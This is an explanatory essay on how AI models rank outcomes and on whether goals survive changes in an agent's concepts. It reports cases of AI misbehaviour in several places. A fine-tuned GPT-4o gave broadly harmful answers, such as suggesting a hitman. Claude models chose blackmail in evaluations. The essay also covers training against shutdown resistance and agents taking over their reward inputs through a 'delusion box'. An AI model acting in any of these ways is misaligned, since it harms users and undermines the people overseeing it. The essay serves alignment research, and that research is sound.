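In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used a program to pick the most informative ones, mainly pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had been compared few times so far. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

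They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x 76% of the time. If both variances are 4, it should choose x 64% of the time.

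To test the fit, the researchers held back some comparisons and predicted them from the utilities. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer cyclic preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of outcome, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted utilities separately for each model and kind of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%.

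### A new pair or a new outcome?

As with the maze agents, these tests used new pairs of old outcomes. Both outcomes in a pair already had fitted utilities, so researchers only had to check which was higher. High accuracy is therefore good evidence of a consistent ordering, but it doesn't show where a model would rank a new outcome.

Two of Mazeika and colleagues' other results come closer. The models' utilities for gambles were close to the expected utility of the prizes, and the match improved with model size. Researchers can therefore use the utilities of familiar outcomes to place a new gamble. For amounts of a good, such as a number of lives saved, the utilities often fitted a simple curve:

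U(N) = a ln N + b

With a and b, researchers can calculate a utility for any number N, including numbers that no question mentioned. They can also compare different goods, and by this method GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But each curve covers only one good, so researchers can't use the curve for kayaks to calculate the utility of a canoe.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a stronger test. They had two models choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They used these choices to fit a utility to each task, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's internal activity after it had read the task.

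The probe's predictions for tasks outside its training data correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When each of 14 topics, such as coding or fiction, was left out of training in turn and used for testing, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe that used a separate program's representation of the text did worse, especially on the left-out topics. So the models' internal activity seems to include some evaluation of a task as well as a description of it.

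This is good evidence that a model evaluates unfamiliar tasks much as it evaluates familiar ones. But the probe can't predict a choice from past choices alone, because the model first has to read the new task.

Another approach is to score the properties of options. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. They labelled 514 questions on 15 features and estimated each feature's effect on a question's Elo score. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered the score by 310 points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

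These estimates can rank new combinations of features because the features' effects add up. If an answer could also be especially helpful, the question gains 204 points, which leaves it 106 points down and raises the chance to about 35%. Like the feature values in the maze experiments, this estimate will be wrong if the features interact.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' preferences extended from free writing to choices. They let models write whatever they liked, then created 20 questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of question people had asked.

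### Wording, order and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities depend on how the question is asked. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across seven languages and when the questions had typing errors, different phrasings or different labels for the options, or appeared in the middle of long software logs.

The order of the options is a bigger problem, because some models often choose option A whichever outcome it is. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model does this when it is indifferent but has to choose. If it picks A for "kayak or horse" and A again for "horse or kayak", averaging over the two orders gives each outcome 50%. Utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without accounting for order.

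This explanation is plausible when two outcomes are nearly tied, but some models have a strong bias towards one position. In six of Wang and colleagues' 20 models, the bias was large enough to turn an even choice between questions into a split of at least 76% to 24%. Without those six, the link between capability and fewer cycles was somewhat weaker. On a set of professional tasks, the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed seven models with strong biases.

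Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single noisy ordering can't explain the models' choices. They asked seven models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50. In one set, the models had to decide which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

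One test of language models' preferences uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x should beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In nearly all cases, the models broke this condition more than random noise would explain, and controlling for wording and order didn't remove the problem.

The condition assumes that noise affects every outcome equally, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then x beats y 57% of the time and y beats z almost always, but x beats z only 63% of the time. A single ordering can therefore break the condition, but it can't produce a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete, because average utilities can't form a cycle.

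Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. For the car dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of 4.9 orderings in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 in people's answers and one in Gemma 4 31B. But it also found nearly five orderings of US cities by population in OLMo 3 7B, although only one order is correct. Several orderings may therefore reflect uncertainty about facts as well as conflicting values.

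### Do these preferences affect a model's work?

A consistent ranking in a questionnaire may not extend to other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

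| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to and worse when the prize was harmful, but how they ranked the prizes made no reliable difference to the quality of their writing. Three of the four kinds of outcome involved saving lives, so even a low-ranked prize was usually good, and a larger contrast might have had an effect. Still, a researcher who knew only a model's fitted utilities would probably have wrongly predicted more effort for the prize the model ranked higher.

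### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training on one kind of case can change a model's answers about many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the response didn't mention.

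The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. For example, when a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

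The insecure code alone can't explain the change, because the broad effect didn't appear when the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for security flaws, for example for teaching. Training on secure code didn't cause it either. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent the model perceives behind the answers, since secretly giving someone unsafe code implies bad intent in a way that giving a teacher a requested example doesn't.

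Models gave misaligned answers more often when prompts resembled their training data. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of code.

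These experiments measured answers to questions, so they don't show that the model acquired a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. But its judgements of outcomes as different as murder and AI rule shifted in the same direction, although the training examples mentioned neither.

### Why does the change spread?

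One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, from their training text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could then strengthen the personas that would produce them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found features that corresponded to misaligned characters. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. A little further training on harmless data could also reverse the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment.

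Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models. Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

A rival explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of training, because updates that help with the narrow task may also alter parts of the network that control unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test that favours the persona explanation. Blocking a small set of persona-related patterns in the model's activity during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same patterns from the updates to the network's weights left the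 rate at 26.6%. If misalignment came simply from updates in those directions, removing them should have reduced it.

Training may also favour a general solution because it is easier to learn. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about research on this question, reports that general misalignment fitted the training examples better than a narrow habit did and was more robust to small changes in the network. This finding is another case of underdetermination, since "write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the examples. The finding is also compatible with the persona explanation, because a model that can already imitate a villain may need only a small change to act like one. According to the post, AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments did not predict that the misalignment would spread.

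*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. After training, models answered the same question less consistently under the same persona. A model that had only adopted a villain's preferences should rank new outcomes as that villain would, but one whose personas are less distinct may rank them erratically.

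### Reasons and examples

If models infer a character from examples, developers might get better results by explaining the reasons for the behaviour they want. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested this in situations where a model could blackmail someone. Its *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that training on good behaviour helped, but that examples in which the assistant also reasoned well about its behaviour helped more.

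Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the post, reports that the model initially chose blackmail in 22% of tests. Training on good responses reduced this to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added reduced it to 3%. The second set also consisted of examples, since it showed the model how to deliberate, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of reasons without examples.

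Anthropic also used training conversations that looked quite unlike the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice based on Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test.

Training a model on data similar to the test can also make the test a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic found that such training lowered the measured rate of misalignment but didn't improve results on held-out audits. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, though they were very different from the tests.

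Anthropic says that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of the post had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, whereas Opus 4 had chosen blackmail up to 96% of the time. The developers used several techniques, so it is unclear how much of this large improvement came from teaching the models reasons. The scores are also weak evidence of how the models would behave in situations unlike the evaluation.

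A smaller experiment is more relevant to ranking new outcomes. Anthropic gave models different documents, called specs, that explained the values behind a set of preferences between cheeses, then trained the models on identical examples of those preferences. In new areas such as art, transport and political opinions, each model favoured options that fitted the values in its own spec. The spec supplied the part of the rule that the examples left open, much as "more caffeine" determined where the drinks robot ranked decaf. Models that had read a spec but hadn't trained on the cheese examples extended its values less well.

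Other tests support teaching reasons, at least in small models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested three behaviours: putting final answers in a box, expressing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. It reports that a behaviour transferred better when training included the reason for it.

Texts that explain values often contain examples of them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studied models that trained on documents about a charter before their final training. Many of the documents showed models following the charter. For two clauses, the researchers replaced these demonstrations with the same amount of general description. The documents' benefit for those clauses shrank by a factor of 0.73 in a GLM model and 0.35 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of the apparent effect of explaining values may therefore come from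 examples within the explanations, which would be a problem for developers who hope to teach behaviour they can't demonstrate.

### Completing a pattern

All these experiments are compatible with the view that a model has values that training can change. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that agents don't need built-in preferences or utilities. Their theory is mainly about people, whom they model as having something like a language model in their brains. On this view, people act by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like theirs.

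One of their examples is a woman called Alice, who sees an apple and a banana:

1. Her brain represents the scene, much as text in a prompt would.
2. It adds relevant memories, such as that Alice is hungry and likes apples.
3. It may ask and answer further questions, such as when her next meal is.
4. It predicts what Alice does next, perhaps that she eats the apple, and she does it.
5. It stores the whole episode as a new memory.

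If Alice remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple, the likely completion changes to eating the banana. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network's weights already contain that knowledge. The same general knowledge lets her respond to a fruit she has never seen. She doesn't look up or calculate a utility in any of these cases.

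Leibo and colleagues treat "Alice likes apples" as one piece of context among many, whose influence depends on the rest, rather than as just a preference written in words. They also think people can learn to list their options, predict the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. They regard this as a habit that a culture may teach for certain situations, and they don't think it underlies every choice.

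Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this view well. Telling a model that it was a world-class essayist improved its essays, while offering it a preferred outcome didn't. A model that bases its essay on what a world-class essayist would write has a reason to write better, but the sponsor's choice of charity doesn't change what such an essayist would write. Emergent misalignment also fits, if the training examples change the model's representation of its own character.

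### What would tell the two views apart?

A language model's choices alone may not be enough to show which theory is right. Leibo and colleagues say their theory can explain anything that rewards or utilities can, and they prefer it because it is simpler. Stable rankings don't refute it, since habits stored in a network's weights can also be stable. Preferences that change with context don't refute the rival view either, because a model's goal could depend on the role it is playing.

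Evidence from inside models is more informative. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma to adopt several personas, including an evil one whose utilities correlated slightly negatively with the normal assistant's (−0.15). A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. That correlation is weak, but it suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing how good a task is, even though they disagree about which tasks are good.

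The researchers could also control Gemma's choices with this representation. Strengthening it for one task and weakening it for the other changed the chance that Gemma would choose the first task from about 1% to 99%. The method also worked under the other personas they tested. So at least one model seems to calculate something like a utility when it chooses, although the role it is playing affects the result. The same method didn't control Qwen's choices, and a probe trained on the normal Qwen couldn't predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

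A more decisive experiment would remove the representation instead of strengthening it, then ask the model to choose between unfamiliar outcomes. If its choices became random but it could still describe the outcomes and its role, that would be strong evidence that it ranks new outcomes by an internal score. If it still chose as its role would suggest, pattern completion would be the better explanation, provided the researchers had checked for other representations that could serve the same function.

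## Can a goal survive a change in the agent's concepts?

A goal can survive a change in the agent's concepts if the agent can work out which parts of its new world model correspond to the things it used to value. Sometimes the old and new models are similar enough for the agent to do this. In other cases, several ways of matching the old concepts to the new ones fit equally well, and the agent can't use its old ranking to choose between them.

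The drinks robot could describe decaf with concepts it already had. De Blanc studied a harder case, in which an agent replaces its whole world model, along with its description of every outcome it has ranked.

### Temperature without atoms

De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the agent's designers write the goal in terms of atoms. Then the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't fundamental or clearly defined and may not appear at all. The region's temperature hasn't changed, but the agent can't calculate how good that temperature is, because its formula takes the movement of atoms as an input.

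The effect of a change in concepts depends on how the agent works. *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a blog post, describes a robot that collects spare change around a house and models the world in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take coins as input but now receives particles, so it produces an error and the robot crashes.

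An agent that keeps pursuing its goal when its concepts no longer fit the evidence may be worse than one that stops. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI safety site founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. Its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it can only consider hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is that a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer, just as it would if it cared only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

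Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of how dangerous such failures are. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the crisis scrambles the agent's utility function so badly that the agent can't affect its utility at all. He rates it highest when the utility function has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change difficult to notice.

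Designers could prevent these failures by never letting the agent change its ontology, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks, and that earlier change could break a goal tied to the old representation.

### Goals about percepts

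Another way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over percepts, the inputs the agent receives from its environment. The set of possible camera images stays the same whatever the agent believes about atoms. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind. It tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel.

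De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. For example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds could take over its own camera and show it those pictures.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) presents Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's more formal version of this worry. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step, and it suspects that its environment contains a "delusion box", which would let it choose its own observations. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would earn if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Ignoring it gives at most rP + (1 − P), since the agent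 might earn the full reward if there is no box. With r = 0.8, using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the box exists, the agent can become almost certain of this by exploring, and it will then use the box.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model. In one example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a regular cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent's sensors show two of the variables, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It could override its sensors, but it would then miss the next irregularity and start guessing badly, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard notes that the incentive to leave the sensors alone disappears in a perfectly predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model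 no longer needs them.

This solution brings back the problem that percepts avoided. The designers don't know what the learned model will look like, so they have to describe what they want, perhaps as "John Smith is healthy", and let the agent search its model for something that fits the description. Hibbard accepts that the match may change as the model changes. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case something fits later.

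A commenter on the page about diamonds argues that this is less serious than it sounds, because an agent can learn what "programmer" means under a new physical theory the same way it first learned the word. On this view, ontological crises mainly threaten agents whose designers wrote the goal directly into one model, which nobody should do anyway. This is a good argument against the diamond example. But an agent that learns its concepts from examples can still learn the wrong one, as the CoinRun agents did, and it can also get the concept wrong when it relearns it in a new model.

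Goals over percepts can also leave outcomes unranked. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over its history of actions and percepts. Some of the agent's hypotheses stop predicting this history after a certain point. If we interpret this as a chance that the agent dies, the utility function must also assign values to histories that end.

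In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its size, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

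This calculation gives no value to the ending itself. Suppose we add a fixed utility b to every history that ends. Under the risky policy, the history is certain to end eventually, so that policy is now worth 2/3 + b and is the better choice if b is more than 1/3. The agent's rewards so far give no information about b. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent needs a rule for choosing under ignorance instead.

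### From four places to five

De Blanc wanted the goal to refer to the world, so he looked for a systematic way to translate it. His method uses a map, φ, from the new world model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states that it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

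U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

The difficult part is finding φ. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. Each model has a table for each action, showing where that action leads from each state, and another table showing what the agent would observe in each state. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when its model changes, so the old and new models have these in common.

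The method also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model by means of the old one, the agent would:

1. translate its new state into old states,
2. use the old model to predict where the action leads,
3. translate the result back into new states.

The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference also uses to compare expected and preferred observations. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

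He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move one place left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1. The other places have a utility of 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, in which the four old places had utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

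| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility under the original goal | Utility under the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

So the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems sensible. This is partly because, in the old model, the agent could see the right end only from place 4, so matching the new right end with any other place would predict the wrong observation. Under the second goal, the new middle place gets 0.503 × 0.2 + 0.496 × 0.6 = 0.398, about halfway between its neighbours.

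The two maps can't make the models match exactly. The new model predicts that an agent moving right from the new middle place will reach place 4, but the simulation through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 36%, place 5 50% and place 3 14%. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends, but the new middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours. This did little harm here, because neighbouring places had similar utilities or none. It could matter more in a corridor with a pit next to the best place.

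De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It needs too much computation for large models, and he leaves open how to extend it to continuous models, to models with time steps of different lengths, and to agents that get new sensors or new ways to act.

### One table, two goals

The program chooses φ using only the structure of the two world models, not the agent's utilities, so the goal can be a bare list of four numbers. The corridor example shows that an agent can sometimes carry a table of utilities into a new ontology without knowing why it assigns those utilities.

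The corridor is consistent with a suggestion by a commenter on *On Goal-Models* that handling ontological crises in full generality strictly requires something like a goal model, an internal representation of how the agent wants things to be. The commenter expects there to be toy examples in which an agent can manage without one, and the corridor is such an example.

A table of utilities leaves out why an agent prefers an outcome. Suppose we change the example so that one robot wants to be at the right-hand wall because there is a window there, and another wants to be three steps from the left-hand wall because there is a power socket there. In the four-place corridor, both robots have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. When the corridor turns out to have five places, the first robot should go to place 5 and the second to place 4. De Blanc's method sends both to place 5 because their tables are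 the same. He mentions standing one step from the end as a possible answer but thinks it stretches plausibility, even though it is the right answer for the robot that needs the socket.

The method also can't give a new state a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst, because every new utility is an average of old ones. If the agent's new model includes something far more valuable than the right end of a corridor, the translated goal can't reflect that.

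One critic of de Blanc's method objects that translated utilities can have artificial jumps. Suppose a robot believes it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and assigns each position a utility equal to its number. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. Positions 30 to 39 correspond to the old position 3, so they all have a utility of 3, and utility jumps to 4 at position 40. A robot at position 31 would see no point in moving to 38, although it presumably wants to get as far along the line as it can.

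One reply to the critic is that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, which can change gradually from one position to the next. The corridor example supports this reply, because the new middle position got an intermediate value. The objection still applies when each new state clearly belongs to one old state.

The critic proposes giving the robot a prior over utility functions, which makes some functions more plausible than others before the robot considers the old table. The robot then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of ten positions equals the old utility for that group. If it favours smooth functions, it might choose U′(x) = x/10 − 0.45, which rises from 2.55 at position 30 to 3.45 at position 39 and averages 3. The critic calls the considerations behind such a prior "meta-preferences", and suggests symmetry and simplicity as well as smoothness.

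Meta-preferences can matter a lot for newly discovered goods. Suppose designers make a robot cautious about one resource, so that it prefers 10 units for certain to a 50% chance of 20. If the robot later discovers a second resource, its old utilities won't make it cautious about that one. The critic concludes that designers must supply good meta-preferences along with the original goal. A robot with such meta-preferences has more than a table of utilities, which supports the commenter's claim about the general case.

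The critic also doubts that an agent usually needs to search for φ. The evidence that leads scientists to a new theory often shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, replaced the old rule for combining velocities with a new one, so physicists didn't have to guess what a velocity was in the new theory. This is fair for physics, where people develop a new theory with the old one in view, but an agent's learning algorithm might not record how its old and new models are related.

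### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that other thing in the same way, unless you have a reason not to.

The page describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake, even when nobody is there to feel it. Then its scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair because they think the universe contains only moving particles and no real heat. Others conclude that heat was the motion of particles all along, so warm water still has everything they valued in it. Similarly, a sock is still a sock after someone learns that it is made of woven threads.

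Moving particles can replace heat in this species' values because they do what heat does. Heat flows from hotter objects to colder ones, just as fast particles pass speed to slower ones when they collide. Heat melts ice, just as fast-moving water molecules break the bonds that hold ice together.

According to Arbital, people who despair on learning that heat has parts have confused a fact with a value judgement, because science hasn't shown that only things without parts are valuable. Arbital acknowledges that an agent could consistently either stop caring about warmth or care about the motion of particles, so consistency alone can't decide between them. Its argument for caring about the motion of particles is addressed to people who are still undecided and don't want to end up valuing nothing.

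This appeal may persuade people, who keep their feelings about warmth whatever theory they adopt, but it won't persuade an artificial agent that lacks such feelings. If designers want the agent to rescue its old values, they have to build in that default.

The default is also unclear when an old concept splits. Suppose the species had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing. It could keep valuing both, or decide that it cared about only one. The diamond-making agent would have a similar problem with carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

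Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Once people know that minds are made of parts, they have to decide how to value a mind that has some parts of a human mind but not others, such as the ability to use complex language. They could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about it. Translating a goal can therefore require a new value judgement as well as better information about the world.

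### When nothing takes the old concept's place

Some concepts have no successor. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed this might have decided that caloric made warm things good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest equivalent, perhaps electricity, but valuing electricity would have nothing to do with what they liked about warmth. Arbital suggests that they go back to the liking for warmth that led them to value caloric, and apply it to the new theory.

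People do something similar when they lose their faith. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing in God but still wants to help the poor, and finds a new reason to do so in a theory of the common good. Pärnpuu also points out that some goals cannot be rescued, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

An agent can go back to an earlier value only if it has a record of it. A table that assigns utilities to amounts of caloric contains no such record. If a goal model represents caloric as good because it makes things warm, the agent can drop caloric and keep valuing warmth. This is the best argument for the commenter's claim about crises in general. In the commenter's own example, too, something that supports the rest of an agent's values turns out not to exist.

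Arbital leaves open how far back an agent should go. Christian beliefs about souls contributed to the growth of opposition to slavery. Someone who has given up those beliefs may still regard equal rights as one of their most important values, and would not want to start again from the feelings people had before anyone thought of equal rights. But many moral theories developed from false beliefs are cruel or incoherent, and starting again would be better than keeping them. A goal model with a record of its reasons would let an agent either keep a value or start again, but wouldn't by itself show which was better.

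*Ontological Crisis in Humans* gives a more pessimistic account of how well people manage. It argues that people have never translated their values into the terms of physics. They still think of the world as made up of themselves, other people and objects, and use physics only where it improves their predictions. This lets them benefit from physics without having to decide which movements of particles count as pain. According to the post, this approach would probably stop working if there were a huge number of copies of one person, or if several minds merged into one. The post also suggests there may be no principled translation, because evolution put together people's everyday world models without any overall plan.

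An artificial agent could also keep its old concepts and add more detailed ones beneath them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent much smaller than its environment needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs anyway. A goal about chairs would then remain defined after the agent learned about quarks. But to tell which arrangements of quarks are chairs, the agent would have to know how the levels relate, which *Embedded Agency* treats as an open question.

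### Natural latents

Some concepts are certain to have a counterpart in any new model of a suitable kind. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions for this. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the two parts are related with latent variables, which are quantities in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to know whether her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Alice and Bob could be the same agent before and after it changes its ontology.

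A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know its value, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose someone fills two cups from a pot that contains either coffee or tea, and chooses the size of each cup at random. The type of drink is a natural latent. If Alice knows that the pot contains tea, she learns nothing new about one cup by looking at the other. If she doesn't know what the pot contains, she can find out from either cup.

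Bob may have no concept of "coffee" or "tea". His model might describe the pot's chemical composition or the plant that the drink came from. But whatever latent variable he uses must determine Alice's. If its value left open whether the pot contained coffee or tea, Bob could infer from finding coffee in the first cup that the second contained coffee as well. This would violate the theorem's assumption that his variable explains how the cups are related.

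Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the entire contents of the first cup as his latent variable, because once he knows them, looking at that cup tells him nothing more about the second. For Alice's variable to be a function of his, the first cup must determine it. He could equally use the second cup, so that cup must determine it too. Suppose Alice's variable combines the type of drink with the colour of the kettle, which has no effect on the cups. It meets the first condition, but nobody can work out the colour from a cup, and Bob's model may not include a kettle.

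In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately, and the theorems allow for this. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol doesn't know how biased a coin is, and thinks that every degree of bias is equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does this again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, unless the coin is close to fair. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's exact bias can work out Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average. (The result of a single fair toss has 1 bit.)

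Temperature is one of their main examples of a natural latent, so their result is directly relevant to de Blanc's first agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any two well-separated regions give almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one region barely helps you predict the other. So if the agent's goal refers to this shared temperature, the goal can survive a change to a model without atoms. Suppose utility is a function of temperature, U = f(T), and temperature is a function of some variable in the new model, T = g(Λ). Then U = f(g(Λ)), and the agent can calculate utility without mentioning atoms. A goal that refers to the movements of individual atoms has no such guarantee.

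This guarantee depends on the old and new models making the same predictions about the two regions. Agents often adopt a new model because the old one made bad predictions, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model got right. Natural latents also don't always exist. If two quantities are only loosely related, neither may be enough to determine what they have in common. Even when a translation g is guaranteed to exist, the agent still has to find it.

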